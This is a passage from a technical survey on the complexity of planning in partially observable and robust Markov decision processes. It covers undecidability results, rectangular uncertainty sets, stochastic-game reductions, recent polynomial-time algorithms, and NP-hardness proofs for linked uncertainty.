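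Winning this game requires making every clause true, so checking a single hidden clause is no longer enough. But the process would need exponentially many states to store the whole assignment. Instead, it stores the value of one randomly chosen variable without revealing which one. After setting the variables, the planner must restate their values clause by clause, and it loses all future rewards if it contradicts the stored value. This procedure repeats for k rounds. If the answer is yes, a planner that restates the values correctly collects a reward of more than k(1 − 2^(−c)). If the answer is no, even a planner that misstates values collects at most k·2^(−c) + 2n, because each misstatement risks the rewards from all the remaining rounds. With 100 variables, c = 3 and 641 rounds, the value is above 560 for yes and below 281 for no.

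An algorithm that estimated every value to within a factor of two could tell these cases apart. The same construction works for any constant factor, so a polynomial-time constant-factor approximation exists only if P = PSPACE. Allowing a fixed absolute error does not help, because multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 makes that error a thousand times smaller relative to the values.

If a POMDP has no negative rewards, a planner can easily determine whether it can get any reward at all, because it only needs to find a sequence of possible transitions that leads to one. Estimating how much reward it can get is hard. These hardness results describe the worst case, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may find good policies for many particular POMDPs.

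### Planning without a time limit

Depth-first search relies on a known horizon. Without one, even blind planning can become undecidable. A blind POMDP is essentially a probabilistic automaton, a model that Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. The actions are letters, and a finite sequence of actions is a word. A word's acceptance probability is the probability that the automaton is in one of a given set of states after reading the word. The threshold problem is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given number.

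This problem was already known to be undecidable in the 1970s. Madani, Hanks and Condon brought the result to planning in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999). Their later journal article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, covers both discounted and undiscounted total reward. The article attributes the undecidability to the combination of having no fixed deadline and having only probabilistic information about the state.

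*Probabilistic Automata On Finite Words* (Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2010) gives a simple proof. One can start from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about tiles that each have one string of 0s and 1s on the upper half and another on the lower half. The question is whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string above and below. For example, if tile A has 1 above and 10 below, and tile B has 01 above and 1 below, then AB spells 101 on both halves, while BA spells 011 above and 110 below. No algorithm solves this puzzle for every set of tiles.

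In the planning version, each action lays a tile, except for one that stops the process. The process has to compare two strings of any length with a fixed number of states, which is possible because a probability can encode a whole string. For example, a hidden switch starts in the "off" position. For each letter, it keeps its position with probability 1/2, and otherwise moves to "on" for a 1 and to "off" for a 0. If x is the probability that the switch is on, each letter changes x to (x + letter)/2, so the binary digits of x are the letters of the string in reverse order. The string 101 takes x from 0 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary.

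Let x be the probability for a switch that follows the upper string and y the probability for one that follows the lower string. At the start, chance secretly picks one of the two switches. A test passes if the upper switch was picked and is on, or if the lower switch was picked and is off, so its probability of passing is

f = x/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2.

This equals 1/2 when the strings match, but a mismatch can push it either up or down. The process therefore runs two independent copies of the test and pays 1 if the first passes and the second fails. The probability of that is

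f(1 − f) = 1/4 − (x − y)²/4,

which reaches 1/4 only when x = y. For AB it is exactly 1/4. For BA, x = 0.75 and y = 0.375, which gives about 0.215.

The strings 11 and 011 both give x = 0.75, but first rewriting every 0 as 10 and every 1 as 11 ensures that different strings give different numbers. The reward also includes a tiny bonus that shrinks with the length of the strings, faster than the penalty for a mismatch can. Every match is then worth slightly more than 1/4, every mismatch is still worth less, and stopping before laying a tile is worth nothing. Some plan is therefore worth more than 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

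The two copies of the test need only 4 × 4 = 16 hidden states, so the undecidability does not come from a large state space. A program could try all sequences of tiles in order of length and would eventually find a match if there was one. But there is no computable limit on the length it would have to check before concluding that no match exists.

### Certain success and almost certain success

It is decidable whether a planner can reach a goal with probability one, which is the almost-sure version of the problem. Only the support of the belief matters here, meaning the set of states that have positive probability. The beliefs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on about the machine all have the same support, sound and worn. A POMDP with n states has at most 2^n − 1 supports, and a policy that depends only on the support turns the process into a finite Markov chain over pairs of a state and a support. Whether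 this chain reaches the goal with probability one depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

The number of supports is exponential, and so is the running time in the worst case. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) lists almost-sure reachability in POMDPs as EXPTIME-complete. The method does not extend to every goal. For example, it is undecidable whether a planner can almost surely make the process eventually enter a set of target states and stay there. The method also does not extend to quantum systems, where Barry and colleagues proved that almost-sure reachability is undecidable. Quantum amplitudes can cancel, unlike ordinary probabilities, so knowing which amplitudes are non-zero now does not determine which will be non-zero later.

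The problem is also undecidable for ordinary POMDPs if the question is whether plans can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one. Suppose a hidden device becomes ready with probability 1/2 on each day of waiting, and the planner has one chance to use it. Waiting k days gives a success probability of 1 − 2^(−k). No plan is certain to succeed, but waiting longer brings the probability arbitrarily close to one, so the value is one. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether its value is one.

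The proof depends on which of two rare events happens first. It starts from an automaton for which the threshold problem with threshold 1/2 is undecidable. (One can raise the threshold in the tile construction from 1/4 to 1/2 by accepting immediately with probability 1/3.) The planner starts either outside or inside a room, with probability 1/2 each, and cannot observe which. It then makes as many attempts as it likes, and in each attempt it runs the automaton n times on words of its choice.

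- If the planner is outside at the start, it enters the room for good the first time all n runs in an attempt accept.
- If it is inside at the start, it falls out for good the first time all n runs in an attempt reject.

The planner succeeds if it is in the room when it stops. Suppose the automaton accepts some word with probability 0.6, and the planner uses that word with n = 20. All 20 runs accept with probability 0.6^20, about 1 in 27,000, and all 20 reject with probability 0.4^20, about 1 in 91 million. After 200,000 attempts, a planner that started outside has almost certainly entered, while one that started inside has only a 0.2% chance of having fallen out. The planner therefore succeeds with probability more than 99.8%. Making the attempts longer and more numerous brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1.

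If no word is accepted with probability above 1/2, then in every attempt "all accept" is at most as likely as "all reject". The planner is then at most as likely to enter as to fall out, so it succeeds with probability at most 1/2. The value is therefore either 1 or at most 1/2, and no algorithm can estimate it with an error below 1/4.

Lusena and colleagues obtained a similar result for the average reward of blind POMDPs. They used Madani and colleagues' construction, which turns a computer program into a POMDP where some policy earns nearly 1 per step if the program halts, and every policy earns nearly 0 if it doesn't. Any useful approximation of the best average reward would therefore solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

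The value-one problem is harder than the halting problem. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014) places it at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so even a computer with a built-in solution to the halting problem could not decide it. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) proves that it stays undecidable even when only one transition is random. The same paper shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for "leaktight" automata, which are roughly those that do not allow races between events of different rarity.

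### Why discounting makes approximation possible

With a discount factor, the planner can again cut the problem off after finitely many steps. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first N steps is worth at most γ^N/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, this requires

20 · 0.95^N ≤ 0.01,

which holds from N = 149 onwards. The planner can therefore find an optimal policy for 149 steps by depth-first search and then act arbitrarily. The result is within 0.01 of the best possible value. This makes near-optimal discounted planning computable, though not practical in general, since with two actions and two observations there are about 10^89 histories of that length.

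The exact question is still undecidable. To see why, take the tile puzzle and pay the planner (1 − γ)/4 for each tile it lays before stopping. If it lays T tiles and then wins the final reward of 1 with probability A, its discounted total is

(1 − γ^T)/4 + γ^T · A = 1/4 + γ^T · (A − 1/4).

Without a match, A never exceeds 1/4, so no policy is worth more than 1/4. A match makes some policy worth more, but the excess shrinks at least as fast as γ^T. A planner that stops after a fixed number of steps, such as 149, may miss a match that takes longer. More generally, truncation with smaller and smaller tolerances eventually determines whether the value is above or below c, unless it is exactly c, in which case the computation never ends.

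Madani and colleagues' statement that their undecidability results extend to approximation holds for the probability of reaching a goal and for average reward, but not for discounted reward with a positive tolerance. Lusena and colleagues list approximation over an infinite horizon as uncomputable in their summary without naming a reward criterion, but the theorem behind this entry is about average reward. Truncating the horizon doesn't help with average reward, because the rewards from any finite number of steps have no effect on the long-run average.

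## Is robust planning still easy when nature chooses each state's probabilities separately?

The planner in a robust MDP sees the state, so it can still keep a table with one value per state. It doesn't know the exact transition probabilities, but if nature chooses them independently for each state and action, computing each entry takes only one extra minimisation. Researchers have long had polynomial-time algorithms for such problems when the discount factor is fixed, but they had none for problems where it is part of the input until November 2026.

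### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out the basic theory in 2005. Let U(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that nature may use when the planner takes action a in state s. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature may choose from each U(s, a) independently of its choices from the others. The name comes from the simplest case, where two unknown probabilities each range over an interval and the possible pairs fill a rectangle.

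Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem studied a weaker condition in 2013. In an s-rectangular set, nature picks a list of distributions for each state, one per action, from a set U(s). It still chooses independently for different states, but U(s) may restrict which distributions it can combine across the actions within a state.

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the optimal worst-case values satisfy the robust Bellman equation

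v*(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s, a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) · v*(s′) ].

Suppose the workshop's owner can try a quick repair on a worn machine and knows only roughly how likely each outcome is. The repair earns nothing that day, and the possible next states have the values below.

| Next state | Value | Estimated probability | Allowed range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
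| worn | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| broken | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

Starting from the estimates, the worst case is found by shifting probability from the best next state to the worst, as far as the limits allow. Moving 0.1 from "sound" to "broken" brings "broken" to its upper limit. Moving another 0.1 from "sound" to "worn" brings "sound" to its lower limit and "worn" to its upper limit. The average value of the next state falls from 6.8 to 5.4, so with γ = 0.9 the quick repair is worth 4.86 instead of 6.12. If another action is worth 5.5 for certain, the robust planner prefers it, even though the quick repair is worth more under the estimates.

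With n possible next states, this method takes about n log n operations, mostly to sort the states by value. If other linear inequalities describe U(s, a), a linear program finds the minimum.

### Fixed or changing probabilities

For discounted problems with (s,a)-rectangular sets, the planner can guarantee the same value whether nature fixes the probabilities once or chooses them again at every visit to a state. This holds even though nature has more options when it can change its choice.

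Suppose the planner always takes an action that attains the maximum in the robust Bellman equation. If today's state is s, today's reward plus the discounted average of v* tomorrow is at least v*(s), whatever distribution nature chooses. The same inequality holds on every later day for that day's state, so the planner's expected discounted total reward from s is at least v*(s), even if nature keeps changing the probabilities.

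For every state and action, nature can pick a distribution that attains the minimum. By rectangularity, these distributions together form an allowed model. In the resulting ordinary MDP, v* satisfies all the inequalities of the linear program for known models, so no policy earns more than v*(s), even if the planner knows the model. The guarantee is therefore at least v*(s) against a changing nature and at most v*(s) against a fixed one. Since it can't be higher against a changing nature than against a fixed one, both guarantees equal v*(s).

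The argument also shows that a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, and that the planner cannot raise its guarantee by learning the probabilities from experience. With a finite horizon, the recursion gives the right value only if nature may choose the probabilities separately for each day, because the ranking of the next states can change as the deadline approaches, and the worst probabilities can change with it.

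### When the planner has to randomise

With s-rectangular sets, a deterministic policy may no longer be enough. Julien Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (also the title of the 2024 survey), give an example. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. The other action leads to the good state with probability 1 − p and otherwise to the bad one. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Nature can choose any p between 0 and 1. The chance of reaching the good state is then as follows.

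| Planner's choice | p = 0 | p = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one action | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the other action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin at each visit guarantees about 2.37 from the start, while a deterministic memoryless policy guarantees nothing. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, nature could make both actions lead to the bad state, and tossing a coin would not help. In effect, nature must choose before the coin lands in the s-rectangular case, whereas (s,a)-rectangularity lets it see the action first.

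Randomising also brings in irrational numbers. Suppose nature can use either of two models, or any mixture of them. In one model, action A wins and action B returns the process to the start. In the other, A loses and B wins. The process then reaches a final state, which pays 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. If the planner chooses A with probability x and the start is worth v, the two models give it

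γ(x + (1 − x)v) and γ(1 − x).

The best x makes these equal. Setting both equal to v gives v² − 2v + γ = 0, so v = 1 − √(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, v is about 0.684, and the planner should choose A about 24% of the time.

Zhong and Ye (2026) prove in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that an s-rectangular problem with rational data can have an irrational value and a single optimal policy, whose probabilities are also irrational. A linear program with rational coefficients has a rational optimal solution if it has any, so no such program can give these answers exactly. The exact algorithms below are therefore for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

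### Nature as the opponent in a game

In the robust Bellman equation, the planner picks an action, nature picks a distribution, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. A turn-based stochastic game has the same structure, since it is an MDP in which an opponent chooses the actions in some states to minimise the reward.

A robust MDP can be turned into a game when each U(s, a) is a polytope, a bounded set described by linear inequalities. The expected value is linear in the probabilities, so nature can always minimize it by choosing a corner of the polytope. The game adds an opponent's state for each pair (s, a), which the planner reaches by taking action a in state s. The opponent then chooses a corner of U(s, a), and chance draws the next state from that distribution. The discount applies to the planner's move but not to the opponent's. For example, if running a worn machine breaks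 it with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, the opponent chooses either 1/4 or 3/4.

A game can be turned into a robust MDP. The planner's states stay the same, and their probabilities are known exactly. Each of the opponent's states gets a single action, and nature chooses any weighted average of the opponent's options there, averaging both the rewards and the probabilities. An average is never worse for the planner than the worst option in it, so nature can hurt the planner exactly as much as the opponent could.

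Translating a game in this way never makes it much larger, but translating in the opposite direction can greatly increase the size. An L∞ uncertainty set lets each probability differ from its estimate by at most δ. With 20 equally likely next states and a small δ, each corner of the set raises ten probabilities and lowers the other ten, so there are 184,756 corners. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, point out that a 2021 paper's claim of a polynomial-time algorithm for such sets was based on a result about games and did not account for this growth.

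### Why the discount factor matters

Robust value iteration applies the robust Bellman equation repeatedly and, like ordinary value iteration, shrinks the error by a factor of γ in each round. The exact value v* is a fraction with polynomially many digits, because it solves a system of linear equations given by some memoryless policy and some choice of corners. Once the error is small enough, rounding to the only such fraction nearby gives v* exactly. Robust planning with polytopes and a fixed γ is therefore in P. But when γ is part of the input, value iteration can need exponentially many rounds.

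In an ordinary MDP, linear programming avoids this problem by using one inequality for each action. In a robust MDP with two corners p and q, v(s) must be at least the smaller of two expressions. This means at least one of two inequalities must hold, but a linear program can only require both. Reversing the inequalities would fix this for nature's choices but create the same problem for the planner's. Rectangular robust planning keeps both properties that made backward induction work, but not this simple linear program.

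The hard case is equivalent to solving a simple stochastic game, in which a token moves between states that belong to a maximising player, a minimising player or chance. At a chance state, a fair coin toss picks one of two successors. The problem is to decide whether the maximiser can get the token to a target with probability at least 1/2. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved in 2009 that simple stochastic games, discounted games and average-reward games are equally hard to solve, up to polynomial factors. A simple stochastic game can last for exponentially many steps, so the discounted version needs a γ exponentially close to 1. The equivalence therefore requires γ to be part of the input.

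Anne Condon showed in 1992 that simple stochastic games are in NP ∩ coNP, and her argument extends to robust MDPs. If the planner can guarantee a value of at least c, a memoryless policy that does so is a witness. Fixing that policy leaves nature with an ordinary reward-minimising MDP, which linear programming can solve. If the planner cannot guarantee c, the list of nature's worst-case distributions is a witness, because fixing them leaves the planner with an ordinary MDP worth less than c. So the problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard, but for more than thirty years nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

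### Strongly polynomial algorithms for a fixed discount factor

Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved in 2013 that a form of policy iteration for turn-based games runs in strongly polynomial time when γ is fixed. Their result also applies to robust MDPs if the input lists the corners of each uncertainty set. Asadi and colleagues proved the corresponding result in January 2026 for L∞ sets, which can have too many corners to list.

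Their algorithm, robust policy iteration, evaluates the planner's current policy by running a second policy iteration for nature. This inner iteration computes the values, shifts probability from good next states to bad ones as in the quick-repair example, and repeats until nothing changes. The outer iteration then switches the planner's actions and starts again.

The hard part is bounding the number of rounds without referring to the length of the numbers. The proof uses a lemma about the sums and differences of a given list of numbers. For instance, 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 give 13 different positive results, all close to one of the original three numbers. In general, the results have few distinct orders of magnitude, however large the numbers are. So if a quantity is always one of these results and keeps shrinking by a constant factor, it can shrink only a limited number of times. Shortly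 after the team proved the general theorem behind the lemma, Aletheia, a mathematics agent at Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version.

In October Zhong and Ye extended the result to more uncertainty sets. These include arbitrary intervals, weighted L1 sets, which limit the weighted total of all deviations from the estimates, and Wasserstein sets, which limit the cost of moving probability from one state to another. For a problem with S states and A state–action pairs, their general bound on the number of operations at a fixed discount factor is

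O((A − S + 1) · [(1 + G)(S³ + C_in) + C_out]).

C_in is the time needed to find nature's worst distributions for one action per state, and C_out is the time needed to find them for all state–action pairs. G controls the number of rounds needed to evaluate a policy, and S³ is the time needed to solve the linear equations in each round. The algorithm is strongly polynomial whenever G, C_in and C_out are polynomial in the number of variables and constraints in the input.

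When nature can choose probabilities from any polytope, its choice at a single state can be as hard as solving any linear program. Zhong and Ye show that linear programming reduces to robust planning even with a fixed discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm for robust planning with every polytope would therefore have solved Smale's ninth problem, which was still open when they wrote.

They also go in the other direction, encoding a fixed sequence of policy-iteration steps in one large linear program instead of writing the robust Bellman equation as inequalities. This program has O(AN) variables and constraints, where N is the total number of states, state–action pairs, variables and constraints in the input. Its optimal solutions give v* and all the optimal memoryless policies. Constructing the program takes strongly polynomial time, and OpenAI's November algorithm solves linear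 programs in strongly polynomial time, so robust planning with a fixed discount factor is now strongly polynomial for all (s,a)-rectangular polytopes.

### Quasipolynomial algorithms for any discount factor

On 5 October OpenAI published a deterministic algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with average rewards. It finds the states whose value is at least zero in

2^{O((log(L + 2))²)}

bit operations, where L is the length of the whole input. This is quasipolynomial. Ignoring the constant, an input of 1,000 bits would take about 2^100 operations, compared with 2^1000 for an exponential method. Lance Fortnow's catalogue of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), groups the paper with others on parity games, in which two players move a token round a graph of numbered states and the numbers that recur for ever decide the winner.

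The algorithm also works for discounted robust MDPs if we first translate the robust MDP into a game and then add a chance move that sends the process back to the start with probability 1 − γ after each step. On average, a run between restarts lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps and earns the discounted value v, so the average reward per step is (1 − γ)v. If we subtract (1 − γ)c from every reward, the new average is at least zero exactly when v is at least c.

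Also in October, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a quasipolynomial bound without using the structure of a game. If two tables of values differ by at most δ in every state, then after one robust Bellman update they differ by at most γδ, because maxima, minima and averages never enlarge a difference. A map with this property is an ℓ∞ contraction, and v* is its only fixed point, the one table that the update leaves unchanged. For d states, with the values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds every value to within ε using at most

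(log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^{C log² d}

arithmetic operations and evaluations of the map, where C is a constant.

A single update gives only partial information about where v* lies. In the state where the current guess is furthest from v*, the update always moves the value in the right direction, since it leaves an error of at most γ times the old one. In other states it may move the value the wrong way, and the planner doesn't know which state has the largest error. Chen, Li and Yannakakis had shown earlier that polynomially many updates are enough to locate the fixed point, but their method took exponential time to choose where to apply them.

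Soleymani and Farina's algorithm keeps a cube that always contains the fixed point. In each round, for every dimension, it moves one of the two opposite faces inwards, which shrinks each side to 7/8 of its length. About 104 rounds reduce the sides to a millionth of their original length, whatever γ is. The hard part is deciding which face is safe to move. The algorithm sorts the dimensions by side length in the current search box, splits them into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each half. The answers are reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face. AdaBoost, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors by a vote, turns them into answers reliable enough to decide which faces to move.

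### Polynomial time for any discount factor

Soleymani and Farina noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding fixed points of ℓ∞ contractions would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts a search method from OpenAI's paper on linear programming, published on 24 November, to find the fixed point of an ℓ∞ contraction in d dimensions. With discount factor 1 − 2^(−b) and tolerance 2^(−q), the running time is polynomial in d, b and q. Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the new results. Simple stochastic games are therefore in P, and by known reductions so are parity games.

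The same holds for (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs with polytopes, even when γ is part of the input. Linear programming performs each robust Bellman update in polynomial time without listing the polytopes' corners, and the search method then approximates v* closely enough that rounding gives the exact values. Linear programming can also perform the update for s-rectangular polytopes, so the same search finds the values to any desired number of digits, although the exact values may be irrational.

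The algorithm is far from practical. In Lu and colleagues' version, the bound on the number of search steps grows like d^60, which is already 10^60 for ten states. The algorithm matters mainly for classifying the problem. For example, Zhong and Ye warned in October that a polynomial-size linear program for robust MDPs with γ in the input would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. This was a reason at the time to doubt that such a program could be found, but it no longer is.

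Lu and colleagues' main theorem gives an algorithm for games with k random positions, where chance decides the next move. The algorithm uses N^{O(2^k)} operations, where N is two plus the total number of positions and edges. The operation count grows very quickly with k, but the algorithm is strongly polynomial for each fixed k.

The algorithm removes the random positions one at a time. To solve a game with k random positions, it replaces one of them with a final state of unknown value x and runs the solver for k − 1 random positions. Whenever the solver compares two numbers that depend on x, the algorithm finds the value y at which they would be equal, solves the game with x = y, and checks whether the true x is above or below y. Each comparison can require a complete run of the simpler solver, so each random position roughly squares the running time, which doubles its exponent. With no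 random positions, this gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for deterministic games with discounted or average rewards. It therefore also covers robust planning with any discount factor when every action has a list of possible next states and nature picks one of them.

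## Why does linking the uncertainty across states make robust planning NP-hard?

Suppose the workshop's owner can restore a worn machine by grinding down one of its parts and then welding it back. Nobody knows which alloy the part contains. A brittle alloy is easy to grind but hard to weld, and a soft one is the reverse. Grinding works with probability p and welding with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The restoration succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which falls to its minimum of 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

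The robust Bellman equation gives a different answer. It is solved backward from the last step, where the worst case is p = 0.9 and the value is 0.1. At the grinding step, the worst case is p = 0.1, and multiplying this probability by the value from the last step gives 0.01. No single alloy has both values of p. The result is instead correct for the rectangular relaxation, the smallest rectangular set that contains the true one, in which the alloy used for grinding can differ from the one used for welding.

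The relaxation never overstates the guarantee, because it only gives nature more options. But it can mislead the owner into preferring another repair that works with probability 0.05. The error also grows quickly with the number of parts. For a job with five such parts in a row, each made of its own unknown alloy, the relaxed guarantee is too low by a factor of 9^5, or about 59,000.

To get the right answer, the planner would have to store a formula for each state instead of a number, with 1 − p before welding and p(1 − p) before grinding. With more steps and more unknowns, these formulas become polynomials in many variables, or ratios of polynomials if the process can revisit a state. Nature then has to minimise such a formula over the whole set. In a rectangular set it can do this one state at a time, but here it can't, because the value of p that is worst for welding is the best one for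 grinding. Checking only the extreme values of p is not always enough. For example, if the two events together destroyed the machine instead of restoring it, the worst value would be p = 1/2.

Links of this kind arise whenever one cause, such as an alloy, a disease or the weather, affects several states. Estimating the parameters from data can also create them. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use past observations to construct an uncertainty set that contains the true parameters with a chosen level of confidence. If that set is an ellipsoid, a large error in one state reduces the size of the errors allowed in the others.

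### Evaluating a single policy

Finding the worst case of a fixed memoryless policy is easy with a rectangular set, because nature faces an ordinary MDP. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that this problem is strongly NP-hard for general convex sets, meaning it is hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the reduction, which starts from an integer program, a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and turns its m constraints into m linear constraints on the transition probabilities.

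The product p(1 − p) gives a short proof of the same kind that starts from 3-SAT:

1. Nature picks a number x_i between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables. Each clause becomes a linear constraint on these numbers. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) becomes x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1.
2. The process draws a variable i at random. It then has to pass two states, the first with probability x_i and the second with probability 1 − x_i. It pays 1 if it passes both and 0 otherwise.

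The planner has no choices, and the expected payoff is the average of the products x_i(1 − x_i). If some assignment satisfies the formula, nature can set the x_i to match it, which makes every product 0. Conversely, if the expected payoff is 0, every x_i must be 0 or 1, and the constraints then ensure that every clause contains a true literal. Nature can always set every x_i to 1/2, but the expected payoff is then 1/4.

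If no assignment satisfies the formula, at least one x_i must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Otherwise, rounding every x_i to 0 or 1 would give a satisfying assignment. The three terms of each clause add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/3. That term would have to be above 2/3, so it would round to 1 and make the clause true. For an x_i between 1/3 and 2/3, x_i(1 − x_i) is at least 2/9, so the worst-case payoff of an unsatisfiable formula is at least 2/(9n).

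Approximating the worst case is also hard, because an algorithm that found it to within any constant factor could distinguish 0 from 2/(9n) and so decide 3-SAT. As with POMDPs, allowing a fixed absolute error doesn't make the problem easier if payoffs can be scaled up. If payoffs must stay between 0 and 1, this proof shows hardness only for errors below 1/(9n).

Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adapt another proof, by Joel Goh and coauthors, in which the constraint linking the states seems mild. The proof starts from the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a directed graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. The states are the n vertices, and the process can move only along edges. Nature chooses the transition probabilities, but the probabilities of the moves into each vertex must add up to 1, as those of the moves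 out of it do. Each visit to the starting vertex earns a reward of 1, so nature can lower the reward by delaying the return.

The extra rule keeps the average return time at n steps or less. Discounting also makes irregular returns worse for nature. With γ = 0.9, returning every four steps gives a reward of 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 2.91, while returning after three or five steps with equal probability gives about 2.94. Nature can therefore bring the reward down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the process always returns after exactly n steps, which is possible if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. This holds even if nature randomises, because by Birkhoff's theorem its probabilities are a weighted average of permutations of the vertices, and if every return takes n steps, the cycle through the start must have length n in each of these permutations.

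### Limiting the number of deviations

A rectangular set is pessimistic because it allows every state to deviate from its estimated model at once. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, reduce this pessimism by allowing at most D states to deviate, each within its own set of possible deviations. If 100 states each deviate independently with probability 0.02, their bound implies that, with probability at least 99%, no more than eight do.

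They prove by a reduction from Vertex Cover that planning against such a set is NP-hard, even if each state's possible models form a line segment between two points. Vertex Cover asks whether some D vertices of a graph together touch every edge. A random walk shows how the two problems can be connected. Let the states be the n vertices, each with at least one neighbour. The process starts at a random vertex and normally moves to a random neighbour each day, but a deviating vertex sends it to a trap. It pays 1 for each vertex it visits over three days. The expected total is then

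1 + Pr(the first vertex does not deviate) + Pr(neither of the first two vertices deviates).

The second term is at least 1 − D/n. The third is zero exactly when the deviating vertices touch every edge, which makes them a vertex cover. Nature can therefore bring the total down to 2 − D/n exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of D vertices. A triangle, for example, needs two vertices to cover it. With D = 2, nature can bring the total down to 4/3, but with D = 1 the total is 2, above the 5/3 that a one-vertex cover would give.

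Mannor and colleagues show that if only the rewards can deviate, a planner can solve the problem in polynomial time, provided that linear functions are easy to minimise over each state's set of possible rewards. In this case the policy alone determines how often the process visits each state, so the damage nature can do is a sum of separate losses, with no products of unknowns. Nature does the most damage by changing the rewards in the D states where the losses are largest.

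Their adaptive version is also tractable. Here nature decides at each step whether to deviate, it can do so at most D times in total, and the planner sees each deviation after it happens. Backward induction needs one value for each state s and remaining budget d:

v_t(s, d) = max_a min { expected total if nature keeps to the estimate, with d deviations left; worst expected total if it deviates, with d − 1 left }.

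When d = 0, only the first option remains. With 50 states, 20 steps and D = 5, the table has 6,000 entries.

Adding the remaining budget to the state restores the Markov assumption, because nature's past choices limit its future ones only through that budget. In the fixed version, nature must make one decision for each state, and that decision applies to every path leading there. On the triangle with D = 1, an adaptive nature observes where the process starts and then traps it immediately, for a total of 1 instead of 2.

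The adaptive version needs a planner who can recognise a deviation. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that a planner normally sees only the next state and cannot tell which probabilities produced it. Mannor and colleagues have in mind events that the planner can observe directly, such as storms or market crashes. They simulated a shop managing its stock over 100 days with occasional rushes of customers. A budget close to the expected number of rushes did about as well as a policy that accounted for the rushes from the start. Planning for no rushes, or for a possible rush every day, did worse.

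### Sets built from common factors

Another way to describe links is through a few common factors. In an r-rectangular set there are r unknown distributions w_1, …, w_r over the next state. Nature chooses each from its own set, and every state and action mixes them in known proportions u_i(s, a):

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i u_i(s, a) · w_i(s′).

Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that evaluating a policy under these sets is NP-hard even for r = 1, when every state and action leads to the same unknown distribution. Early papers had claimed that a planner can evaluate policies and find the best one in polynomial time. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the hardness proof.

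The proof starts from the clique problem, which asks for k vertices of a graph that are all linked to one another. Nature picks a distribution p over the vertices, and from every vertex the process jumps to one drawn from the same distribution p. The reward is 0 for a jump between linked vertices and 1 for a jump between unlinked vertices or back to the same vertex. If nature spreads p evenly over a clique of k vertices, the process earns a reward only when it draws the same vertex twice in a row, so its average reward is 1/k. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the largest clique gives the lowest possible average, so the worst-case average determines the size of that clique. Estimating the size of the largest clique to within a constant factor is known to be NP-hard, so estimating the worst-case average to within a constant factor is NP-hard too, even though every reward is 0 or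 1.

The original claims are correct if the reward depends only on the current state and action. One can then split each step into two moves. The process first moves to a new state for factor i with the known probability u_i(s, a), then to an ordinary state drawn from w_i. Only the transitions out of the r new states have unknown probabilities, and nature chooses these independently for each new state, so the enlarged problem is (s,a)-rectangular. The discount factor becomes √γ because each step now takes two moves.

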